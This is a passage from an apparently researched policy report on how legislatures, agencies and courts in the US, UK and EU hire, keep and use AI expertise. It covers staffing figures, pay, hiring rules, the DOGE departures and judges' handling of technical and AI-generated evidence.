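| GAO team | A day or more | $50 million a year for the whole team | While Congress funds it |
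| Course for an existing aide | Days | Small | Until the aide leaves |
| Revived OTA | About two years | $100 million a year | While Congress funds it |

The GAO has requested $910 million for 3,210 posts in 2027, or about $283,000 each, which covers buildings, computers and support staff as well as pay. At that rate, a team of 175 costs about $50 million a year. An adviser in a member's office would probably cost less. The estimate for a revived OTA comes from Zach Graves, Hammond's colleague, in Transformer. The two-year figure is a guess based on the original OTA, which Congress created in October 1972 and which had only 42 staff in fiscal year 1974.

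Fellowships look cheap partly because someone else pays for them. Suppose that a fellow and a permanent hire each cost $200,000 a year and need three months to learn how Congress works. A fellow who stays 12 months provides nine useful months, at about $22,000 a month. An employee who stays for the average of 3.1 years provides 34, at about $18,000 a month. If learning the job takes six months, a useful month costs about $33,000 for the fellow and $20,000 for the employee. But the fellow's knowledge of AI is more current, and bringing in a new fellow each year keeps it current. An office could do well to have both a permanent aide who remembers why the last bill failed and a fellow who knows what the newest models can do.

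Most House members could not easily afford either one from their own budgets. Their offices have about 15 staff on average, only eight of them in Washington, and the law caps permanent staff at 18. Committees are a better place for permanent specialists. Congress has about 40 committees, and giving each party one technical adviser on every committee would cost about $23 million a year at the GAO's rate, roughly half the OTA's cost in today's money.

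Those advisers could help only with bills that pass through a committee. According to Goldschmidt, more than half of the major legislation that reached the Senate floor in 2013 and 2014 had bypassed committees, as had about 40% in the House. Party leaders' offices negotiate many of those bills, so at least a few of the specialists would need to work there.

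## Hiring and losing AI specialists in government agencies

An agency that enforces AI rules needs more specialists than a congressional committee does, because its staff have to test models, check what companies submit and defend their findings against the companies' lawyers. Since 2023 governments have tried several ways of hiring such people quickly. How many they end up with depends on two quantities:

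specialists in post = hires per year × average years each one stays

An agency that hires 50 specialists a year and keeps each one for two years will level off at 100 specialists. It can reach 200 by hiring twice as many each year or by keeping each one twice as long.

### The AI Talent Surge

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge. According to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026), the order sought "AI and AI-enabling talent". The phrase covered people who could build, manage or monitor AI systems, as well as people who could train other staff or advise on AI's legal and social effects.

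In an ordinary federal hire, an agency advertises the post, scores the applicants, gives veterans a preference and chooses from the top of the list. Over the previous decade agencies had gained several ways to shorten this:

- Direct-hire authority lets an agency appoint a qualified person without ranking everyone who applied.
- With a pooled certification, several agencies choose from one list of candidates whom assessors have already approved.
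- Flexible ranking sorts candidates into broad groups, so a manager doesn't have to take whoever scored a point higher.
- A fixed-term appointment brings someone in for a set period without creating a permanent job.

Biden officials also hired a recruiter, Angelica Quirarte, who had already brought hundreds of technologists into federal and state government through a nonprofit. She helped hire about 250 AI experts in less than a year, according to Bennett's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* in TIME. The recruits used AI to look for ways to cut Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. This work had little to do with overseeing AI companies, but people who have built AI systems know how they fail and can ask better questions of companies selling them to the government.

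Published counts of the surge range from about 200 to 750, mostly because they measure different things.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 200, or about 250 | AI experts who joined |
| 318 | Technical jobs in 2024 that asked for AI skills |
| More than 500 | Further hires planned from September 2024 to September 2025 |
| 750 | All AI and AI-enabling hires projected by September 2025 |
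| About 25 | Recruits still in government in spring 2025, by Quirarte's estimate |

*A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) gives both the 250 hires that the White House reported by October 2024 and the plan for 500 more. The largest figure, 750, is probably the sum of the two. Brookings dates that projection to April 2024, when some of the 250 had probably not yet been hired. Either way, 750 was the number planned for a date eight months into the next president's term, not the number of people the surge hired.

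The figure of 318 comes from Brookings' analysis of job listings, where such roles made up about 9% of technical jobs in 2024, up from none in 2016. About three quarters of the listings that mentioned AI date from before 2024, so agencies had been looking for these skills for years and the order sped up an existing trend.

### Why most of the recruits left

Quirarte told Bennett that about 10% of the recruits were still in the federal government. This is one recruiter's estimate, but several other former officials said that most had left.

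Recently hired AI specialists were easy to dismiss because new career civil servants usually serve a probation period with few rights of appeal, and people on fixed terms also have weak protection. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led for its first four months, dismissed thousands of employees in these two groups, including hundreds of recent technology hires. DOGE also took over the U.S. Digital Service, a White House technology team. Musk closed 18F, an office in the General Services Administration that built digital services for other agencies, including a free tax-filing system.

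These cuts fell hardest on the employees with the least legal protection, most of whom were recent hires. Those who left probably understood AI better than the colleagues who stayed, so the turnover lowered the government's average competence in AI.

If the recruits arrived evenly through 2024 and most left by the end of March 2025, they served roughly nine months on average. At 250 hires a year, that would sustain a staff of about 190 specialists. An average stay of three years would have sustained about 750 at the same rate of hiring.

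Frazier warned in February 2025 of a plan to dismiss 497 probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the US AI Safety Institute. He then treated this as the loss of about 500 AI experts. That number is too high, because some of the 497 worked on subsidies for chip factories and others probably had no AI expertise.

### The wider loss of technology staff

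Between 20 January and 31 December 2025, 19,519 people left federal jobs in information technology, computer science, computer engineering, data science and telecommunications, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). The net loss was 17,228, so about 2,290 people joined.

19,519 − 17,228 = 2,291

About eight and a half people left for every one who joined. Most of those who left probably ran networks and maintained older systems, so the figure overstates the loss of AI expertise. Losing them still makes AI harder to use and oversee, because an agency can't properly check an AI tool if nobody understands the database behind it.

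Formal layoffs forced out only about 450 of these people. The rest retired, resigned or accepted the government's offer of continued pay for resigning early. Bennett's account of hundreds of fired technology recruits can still be right if the 450 doesn't include people dismissed during probation.

The cuts also made the federal workforce older. People under 30 fell from 8.9% of employees to 7.9% in a year, according to a Partnership for Public Service report described by MeriTalk (2026). Their number fell more sharply than their share because the whole workforce was shrinking. If the workforce fell by about 250,000 from 2.4 million, as Brookings' estimate implies, the number of employees under 30 dropped from about 214,000 to 170,000. That is a fall of a fifth, twice the rate for the whole workforce. The year's very high turnover moved the government further from the generational change that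 many reformers hope turnover will bring.

### The US Tech Force

In December 2025, as that year's losses ended, the administration announced the US Tech Force, which aimed to place 1,000 early-career technologists in agencies for two years each. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, runs the applications centrally. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) and Nextgov/FCW give figures on the program's pace.

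| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OPM launches the programme |
| Early 2026 | 6,000 applications |
| April 2026 | OPM begins to offer candidates to agencies |
| May 2026 | About 200 hired, 10 at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| 17 November 2026 | Just about 500 at work |

Scott Kupor, who runs OPM, said the programme was "going really well", although it had reached half its goal after eleven months. Hiring has sped up, with about 440 people starting work between June and mid-November, or nearly 90 a month. At that pace the first cohort would be complete in about May 2027, when the first arrivals would have a year left of their two-year terms. To keep 1,000 people in the programme, the government would have to recruit 500 a year.

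The 500 engineers amount to less than 3% of the net loss in 2025, and a full cohort would amount to less than 6%. Agencies also hire technologists in other ways, so these figures don't give the full balance for 2026. *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes a plan to recruit hundreds of engineers for the military, and NASA has a similar scheme. The U.S. Digital Corps, an older fellowship, graduated its largest class in July (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). In August OPM told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans and set a goal that at least a third of outside hires be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). However, a recent graduate can't immediately replace an engineer who spent 15 years on the tax system, even if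 the two count equally in the totals.

### The administration's account and its critics'

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, acknowledged that the departures had caused "quite a bit of disruption". But he told Nextgov/FCW that "disruption is not intrinsically a bad thing" and that he had seen no major system failures across the government. Kupor said that agencies had lacked technical skills for years before this administration, and that the Tech Force was one of several ways to address the shortage. Asked whether the headlines about layoffs had hurt recruiting, he answered "unequivocally no". The administration also stresses that most of the people who left were not laid off.

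Many who left dispute that their departures were voluntary. Some told reporters they quit because their workplaces had become toxic or because managers threatened them with layoffs. The email that first offered early resignation warned staff that the government could not guarantee their jobs. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, said the administration was duplicating teams it had shut down, and feared it would fill the gaps with "loyalists" rather than expert, nonpartisan staff. The Partnership's report suggests that keeping the old programmes might have cost less than building new ones.

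The evidence partly supports both sides. Kupor is right that the shortage is old, since a national commission on AI warned of an "alarming talent deficit" in 2021. But a long-standing shortage is a reason to keep specialists, and it doesn't explain why the government dismissed people it had recruited a year earlier to fill that gap. In April 2025, soon after the dismissals, the White House budget office told agencies to recruit people with experience building and running AI systems.

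Barbaccia's point about system failures is true but doesn't cover delays. Nextgov/FCW reports that the departures stalled the overhaul of a public health system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis and slowed the modernisation of tax systems, and delays like these rarely look like failures. All six agencies that lost the most IT managers were advertising IT jobs again by early 2026, though agencies of that size nearly always have some vacancies.

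Frazier considers another possible defence, that removing cautious staff would speed up AI development. He replies that NIST does technical work for policies that others set. This answer is fair for NIST as a whole but weaker for its AI Safety Institute, which, he writes, Biden's officials set up to pursue their emphasis on reducing AI's risks. A new government may reasonably change that emphasis, but it would still need people who can tell whether a model is dangerous.

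### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute in London comes closest to building AI expertise quickly and keeping it. Britain set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it tests advanced models before and after companies release them. It had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to the advertisement for its next director (AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*). The institute says this is the largest government technical team in the world working on AI safety and security.

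The AI Security Institute drew its leaders from organisations that already had AI expertise. Its chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency (AI Security Institute). The institute's own recruiters also approach researchers and engineers at AI companies directly (AI Security Institute).

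It is harder to judge how well the institute keeps these people, because it doesn't seem to have published how long its technical staff stay. It has advertised for a "Pay and Reward Lead" and describes the role's work on pay, allowances and retention as a top priority for its director and chief technical officer (AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*), so it probably hasn't solved the problem. If technical staff stayed two years on average, the institute would need about 50 technical recruits a year to keep a team of 100.

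### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. If each post cost $283,000, as at the Government Accountability Office, $10 million would pay for about 35 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number could be higher if other parts of NIST lend staff.

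CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think that being closer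 to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Even if it does, specialists who want to publish their results have less reason to join while the centre keeps its results private.

Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, has a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee advanced the bill in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A statute would make the centre harder to close or rename, though the Office of Technology Assessment was also created by law and still closed after Congress stopped funding it.

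### The EU's AI Office and national authorities

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine companies and to demand information and access to models. Counts of its staff differ because some cover the whole office and others only the units that enforce the law.

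| Date | Whole office | Staff working on the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | 71, in two units |
| During 2027 | | About 40 more planned |

The 2024 figures come from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (*Getting serious about AI rules*, 2024). The later total comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, who also counted more than 40 people in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, probably the same unit at a slightly different date. The combined figure of 71 for that unit and the one responsible for regulation and compliance comes from *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act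 Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis).

The EU AI Office grew by about 55 people in a year and a half, or about three a month. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission's 40 new posts would bring the two enforcement units to about 111 if nobody left, but some of those posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff rather than AI experts.

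National authorities are further behind. Each of the 27 member states had to designate a single point of contact for the AI Act by 2 August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) notes that the Commission's list had eight by March 2026. The list shows only that many governments were late, since a country could have named an authority without telling the Commission, and a listed authority could still have nobody who understands AI. The EU has since given governments more time by postponing the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027.

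### Pay

In 2025 the ordinary US federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200. That year Anthropic advertised research posts in San Francisco with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The British institute pays its technical staff an allowance on top of the civil service scale. Its 2025 advertisements offered researchers between £65,000 and £145,000 in total, and its next director will earn between £100,000 and £162,500. These are high salaries for British officials, but a senior researcher could earn far more at an AI company.

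The Civil Service allowance probably helps with recruitment, since the institute has hired from leading companies. But those recruits also got access to unreleased models and a chance to influence government policy, and nobody has measured how many would have come without the extra pay.

Money alone is not enough to staff an AI team. Another British team, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for the civil service, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. Its department attributed the underspend mainly to recruitment delays. In June 2025 the team had 46 people instead of the 70 it had promised. If the hiring process caused the delays, higher salaries would not have helped much.

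### Hiring rules

AI companies normally take about a week from application to a new employee's first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission enforces the rule that British civil servants be hired through fair and open competition. In 2024 the AI Security Institute told the commission that this kind of competition was too slow for the people it wanted to hire, and the two worked out an alternative.

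1. The law lets the commission exempt an appointment from open competition when the civil service needs it.
2. Instead of asking for an exemption each time, the institute got approval for a whole class of appointments, within limits on the type of role.
3. Each candidate still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews.
4. The institute reported regularly on whom it hired, and the commission publishes the more senior exemptions.
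5. When the reports showed that the institute was keeping to the conditions, the commission let it make more appointments this way.

The commission has since extended the method to other organisations, which suggests that it found the risks acceptable. However, this is the regulator's account of its own reform, and it includes no hiring times from before and after the change. The institute's growth fits the claim that the change worked, but its pay allowance and recruiters could also explain it.

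The exemption lets the institute hire specialists quickly but on less permanent terms, so keeping them remains a problem. The commission's records list the institute's head of testing, for example, on a 24-month temporary appointment (Civil Service Commission (2025)).

The Tech Force's figures show that much of the American delay comes after agencies have chosen their recruits. In May 2026 agencies had chosen about 200 people, but only 10 had started work, and the rest were waiting for the formalities to be finished. Dawn Zimmer, chief information officer at the Department of Energy, called the onboarding lengthy and asked for a faster process. Pete Waterman, who directs the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote on LinkedIn in August that the preference for veterans had made Tech Force hiring difficult. His agency then put him on leave for a time, which may discourage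 other officials from explaining what slows hiring.

The EU's process has more steps. Applicants for the new posts must register in a general database of contract staff and fill in a separate form. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), if a post suits them, they may have to take multiple-choice tests and then attend an interview, and passing doesn't guarantee an offer.

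| Route | Time to start work |
|---|---|
| AI company | About a week |
| AI fellows in Congress, 2023 | About two weeks |
| US Tech Force | Five months from launch to the first ten arrivals |
| EU AI Office, 2026 call | Four to sixteen months after applications close |

After the September 2026 deadline, applicants for the EU posts will have to wait until some point in 2027, when the Commission expects the posts to open. An engineer with another offer is unlikely to wait that long. The posts also depend on a budget that the EU has yet to agree on.

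### Security clearance and nationality

Staff who test whether a model could help someone build a weapon need access to secrets. A scientist's job in the British institute's strategic awareness team requires a security clearance, and applicants for that clearance must normally have lived in Britain for two years (AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*). A researcher who first moved from California to London in January 2027 would therefore normally have to wait until 2029.

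An institution can limit vetting to the jobs that need it, though removing it altogether would be reckless. The institute requires a lower level of vetting for its pay lead than for its director. It could also give researchers unclassified work while they wait to be cleared. No agency seems to have published a comparison showing how many more specialists it gains this way.

The AI Office's posts are open only to EU citizens, which rules out British, American, Canadian and Indian applicants, even if they have lived in Brussels for years. The British institute's director can be a British or Irish citizen, a Commonwealth citizen with the right to work in Britain or, under certain conditions, an EU citizen. This wider pool and Google DeepMind's presence in London probably help to explain why the institute has found technical staff more easily.

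### Conflicts of interest

Many people who know how to test advanced models learned to do it at the companies whose models the government wants to test. A recruit who still owns shares in one of these companies could gain or lose a lot of money from a single finding. Agencies usually require recruits to sell their shares or stay out of cases that involve their former employer.

Both remedies, divestment and recusal, limit the expertise an agency gets. Someone who expects a company's shares to rise may refuse the job rather than sell. Someone recused from work on one of five leading developers can cover only the other four, and may be the person at the agency who knows the fifth best. Stier raised similar questions about the Tech Force, including whether recruits could maintain relationships with their previous employers.

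The European Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to its posts, but neither it nor the British institute seems to have published how many applicants such rules put off. Looser rules would probably speed up hiring, but they would also make findings easier to challenge, because a company that dislikes a test result could point to a tester's shares in a competitor.

### Job security

The Talent Surge is the best evidence that insecure posts can cancel out the gains from quick hiring. It is less clear whether its end also discouraged later applicants. Deirdre Mulligan, who directed the White House's AI office under Biden, expected many people to "think twice" about working in government. Yet the Tech Force had six applicants for every place within about two months. That supports Kupor's view for early-career engineers, many of whom have little to lose from a two-year post, but it is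 weak evidence about experienced specialists who would have to give up a secure job.

Short terms also weaken recruits' influence. Brookings points out that permanent staff who dislike a change can wait for fixed-term technologists to leave. Stier doubts that a force that "parachutes in for a short period of time" can bring lasting improvement. Recruits on short terms also have less reason to learn an agency's own rules.

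The AI Office hires contract staff for one year and can extend their contracts to a total of six. This lets the office keep people who do well but gives new staff little job security. The British government expects the institute's director to stay at least three years, though the contract does not require it.

In November 2026 a member of the House introduced a bill to give federal technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Suppose the Tech Force recruits 500 people a year. If all of them left after two years, it would sustain 1,000 technologists. If half stayed for six years, the average stay would rise to four years, and the same recruiting would sustain 2,000.

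## How courts handle technical evidence

An agency can have its specialists write a careful rule on AI and still lose when a company challenges the rule in court. At about 5% turnover a year, half of today's life-tenured federal judges will still be on the bench in 2039, so the courts have to handle AI mainly with the people they already have.

### What judges now decide for themselves

Under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in 1984, federal judges deferred to an agency's reading of an unclear law if that reading was reasonable. The Court abandoned the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now find the best reading themselves. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that agencies "have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities".

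Suppose Congress required developers to test any model that can "act autonomously", and an agency applied the requirement to models that need a person to approve each step. Before 2024, a court would have accepted the agency's reading if it was one of several reasonable ones. Now the judge has to decide whether such a model acts autonomously, which is hard to do well without knowing how closely users check each step before approving it. The judge may find the agency's explanation persuasive but does not have to follow it.

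Justice Elena Kagan objected that judges lack the knowledge to answer such technical questions. Her dissent gave the example of deciding when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein, and at the hearing she had cited AI as a subject on which Congress cannot see far ahead. Roberts answered that the parties, and the outside groups that file briefs, know the subject and can explain it. His answer is fair when both sides have technical staff, but weaker if the agency has lost the people who would have prepared its explanation.

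After *Loper Bright*, judges still defer to an agency's findings of fact when it has enough evidence for them, and Congress can still expressly let an agency define a term. The ruling binds only federal courts, so state courts will interpret the AI safety laws of New York, California and Illinois under their own rules on deference.

Even the Supreme Court makes technical mistakes. The day before *Loper Bright*, it paused an air pollution rule in an opinion that repeatedly referred to nitrous oxide, which is laughing gas, instead of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog. The justices and their clerks had missed the error, which the Court later corrected and which didn't affect the result.

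### The Daubert test

The judge decides whether a jury may hear the parties' expert witnesses. Most American courts once asked only whether experts in the field generally accepted the witness's method, a test from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 case about an early lie detector. In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine the reasoning as well, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, where families blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects. It suggested several questions:

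- Can anyone test the method, and could a test show that it is wrong? This property is called falsifiability.
- Have other experts reviewed the method, and has a journal published it?
- What is its error rate, meaning how often does it give the wrong answer, and do any standards control its use?
- Do experts in the field generally accept it?

Suppose a family sues over a chatbot that encouraged self-harm, and the company's expert testifies that the model passed its safety tests. The judge should ask whether those tests could have caught the behaviour. If they consisted of short, polite questions, a model that becomes dangerous after hours of conversation could have passed them.

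Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who agreed with only part of the decision, doubted that judges could do this. He wrote that he was "at a loss to know what is meant" by making a theory's scientific status depend on falsifiability, and suspected that some federal judges would be too.

### Whether judges can apply the test

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) supported Rehnquist's suspicion. It reports a telephone survey of 400 randomly sampled state judges, with a response rate of 71%. The judges overwhelmingly wanted to act as gatekeepers for scientific evidence, whichever test their state used, but only 5% clearly understood falsifiability and 4% error rate. These figures may understate how judges perform in court, because explaining an idea to an interviewer is harder than following a good lawyer who applies it to the case at hand.

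Most of those judges have probably retired by now. CSAFE (2025), an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarised a newer survey in which judges on average still underestimated the error rates of most forensic methods, though less than lawyers, lay people and some forensic practitioners. The questions were different, so the two surveys can't show whether the new judges understand error rates better than the old ones. Judges who reported more training also said they excluded more evidence. The training may have made them stricter, or stricter judges may have sought more training.

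Daubert changed how judges behaved. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Miletich and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. The share who had admitted all the expert testimony in their latest civil trial without limits fell from 75% to 59%. If 5% of judges were replaced each year, about 30% would have changed in that time. Replacement alone could explain the fall only if the new judges were 53 percentage points more likely to limit or exclude an expert than the judges they replaced, so most of the change must have come from sitting judges.

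Stricter judges don't necessarily understand the science better. Studies of published opinions from those years found that judges scrutinised experts more actively but still relied more on general acceptance than on the newer questions. Some courts applied the test wrongly for decades. In 2023 the judiciary amended Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, partly because many courts were leaving juries to resolve doubts about reliability that judges should have settled first (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

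### Experts who work for the court

Federal judges can appoint their own expert under Rule 706, but they seldom do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, reported in 1993 that only one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed one, and most of those had done so only once. Judges are used to letting the parties present the evidence, and finding a neutral expert takes time.

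The best-known case of a judge appointing neutral experts shows that they can be useful but slow. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the research. More than two years later, they reported that the research did not show that the implants caused the diseases at issue. Conflicts of interest would make neutral experts on advanced AI even harder to find.

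A judge can also hire a technical adviser, who explains the subject in private and gives no evidence. This helps a judge who needs to learn the basics, but the parties can't cross-examine the adviser and may never find out about a mistake. Some judges instead ask both sides to give a tutorial in open court, where each can correct the other.

Judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which has chapters on subjects such as statistics, DNA and toxicology. The third edition, published in 2011, had no chapter on AI. The fourth added one, but it did not appear until the end of 2025. Judges can learn from the manual what an error rate is, but with 14 years between editions, they can't rely on it to learn what the newest models can do. The manual can also become a political target. In early 2026, the Federal Judicial Center withdrew the new edition's chapter on climate science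 after Republican attorneys general complained about it.

### Specialist courts

Another solution is to send technical cases to judges who see many of them. Ginsburg, a federal appeals judge, and Wright, who also co-wrote the study of antitrust appeals, tried to test this in *Antitrust Courts* (2013). They planned to compare how much specialist and generalist competition courts relied on economic research, but gave up because few courts had ruled on the same questions and courts in many countries rarely cite anything except law. They found no solid evidence that specialists even decide cases faster.

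Antitrust made up less than 0.5% of the cases in American trial courts, and a judge who sees one antitrust case every year or two is likely to learn more slowly than one who sees them every week. AI disputes are probably at least as rare for most judges today.

Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal can bring in expertise without waiting for judges to retire. A senior lawyer or judge chairs each panel of three, and the other two members can be economists, accountants or business people. Canada's competition tribunal also mixes judges with lay members. A similar panel could include a machine learning researcher when a developer appeals against an AI regulator. American federal courts could not easily copy this model, because the Constitution reserves their judicial power for judges with life tenure.

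Patent law is the main American experiment with judicial specialisation. Since 1982 one appeals court, the Federal Circuit, has heard nearly all patent appeals. In 2011 Congress began a ten-year pilot programme in 14 trial districts, where judges could volunteer to take patent cases and their colleagues could pass theirs on to them. Because the judges volunteered, comparing them with their colleagues can't fully separate the effect of experience with patent cases from that of interest in the subject.

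Experience alone may not do much to improve how judges handle technical evidence. In 2008 the law professor David Schwartz examined whether trial judges got better at interpreting patents as the Federal Circuit reviewed more of their rulings. He found no sign that it overturned the more experienced judges less often. The study relies on the Federal Circuit to judge correctly whether the trial judges were right, though, and the court's critics thought its own rulings were inconsistent.

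Specialisation can also distort where people sue. By 2021 patent owners were filing nearly a quarter of all American patent cases with one judge in Waco, Texas, a former patent lawyer who had welcomed them. Waco was not in the pilot programme. In 2022 the district's chief judge began spreading Waco's patent cases among a dozen judges. Ginsburg and Wright point out that a court with exclusive jurisdiction over a subject avoids this problem, because plaintiffs cannot choose another court.

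Judges with technical expertise and specialist courts can also disagree. William Alsup, a federal trial judge in San Francisco, had written computer programs as a hobby for years when he heard Oracle's lawsuit against Google over the Java programming language. In 2012, aged 66, he ruled that copyright did not protect the parts of Java in dispute. The Federal Circuit, a specialist appeals court, overturned him in 2014. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled for Google on the grounds that its copying was fair use, without deciding whether Alsup had been right about copyright.

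A general AI court would be hard to design, because AI turns up in copyright, employment, medical and criminal cases that have little else in common. A specialist body makes more sense for one narrow task, such as reviewing a regulator's decisions about safety tests.

### Law clerks and AI errors in rulings

If all of a court's law clerks leave after a year, t in the replacement equation is 1. They take what they learned about AI with them, so the group's understanding improves only if each class arrives knowing more than the last. Judges can influence this through hiring, and those on the Federal Circuit often choose clerks with science or engineering degrees.

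One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues expected new clerks who understood AI well to have a "trickle up" effect on its use, but the survey found little sign of this by December 2025. About 40% of judges said others in their chambers used AI for legal research, compared with 30% who did so themselves. The true gap may be larger, since some judges said they didn't know what their staff did. A third permitted AI in chambers, a fifth formally banned it, and about a quarter had no official policy.

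The judge who feared that AI was weakening the clerks of 2030 could also be right, because more clerks may use AI while fewer can check its output.

Two federal judges retracted rulings from July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors such as invented quotations. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had paused a state law on diversity programmes. In letters that the Senate Judiciary Committee released in October, the judges said that an intern in Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

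Staff brought AI into these chambers without the ability to check its output. Both judges failed to make sure that someone read the cited cases. That requires no knowledge of AI, so their ages, about 60 and 78, don't explain the failure well. Wingate responded with traditional checks, ordering a second person to review every draft and having staff attach printed copies of the cases. The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, then 92, pressed both judges for an explanation.

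Young staff can also catch these errors. A clerk to one of the judges in the survey finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. It cited 11 cases, 10 of them fake. Mistakes also come from outside chambers. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had signed an order, apparently drafted by a lawyer, that relied on cases that did not exist. One surveyed judge, who has had 3,500 to 5,500 cases at a time, doubted they would notice a fake citation unless the opposing lawyer did.

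Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports on interviews with 13 early adopters by the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute. Several said they treated AI like a judicial intern and gave it only questions whose general answer they already knew. The rule is a sensible safeguard on familiar subjects, but it doesn't help judges with unfamiliar technical questions, where they most need help.

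### Proposed Rule 707

AI output can also reach a jury without an expert to explain it. Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is unclear whether it applies when a police technician runs a photograph through a facial recognition program and reports the match without knowing how the program works. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract posted in Solum 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

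The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules began studying AI in 2023. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Public comments, submitted between August 2025 and February 2026, were divided. Civil liberties lawyers said prosecutors were already using such evidence, while others saw no problem to fix yet. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

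In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule to cover only AI. Under the new version, a party would have to give notice and ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. The accompanying note lists questions for the judge:

- Do the training data represent the people involved in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances?
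- Have evaluators independent of the developer had access to it?

The note says judges should usually exclude evidence from a system if nobody can explain how it reached its answer, unless an expert can show, for instance through validation studies, that the system rarely makes mistakes. The exception is sensible because even developers often can't explain a particular output of a large model. But it makes the decision depend on error rates, which only 4% of the state judges in the 2001 survey clearly understood.

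The committee decided to consult technical experts before going further, and its parent committee agreed in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. It scheduled a symposium for October on whether the rule was needed. By November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Federal rules published for comment in August normally take effect in December two years later, so if the new draft came out in August 2027, it would take effect in December 2029.

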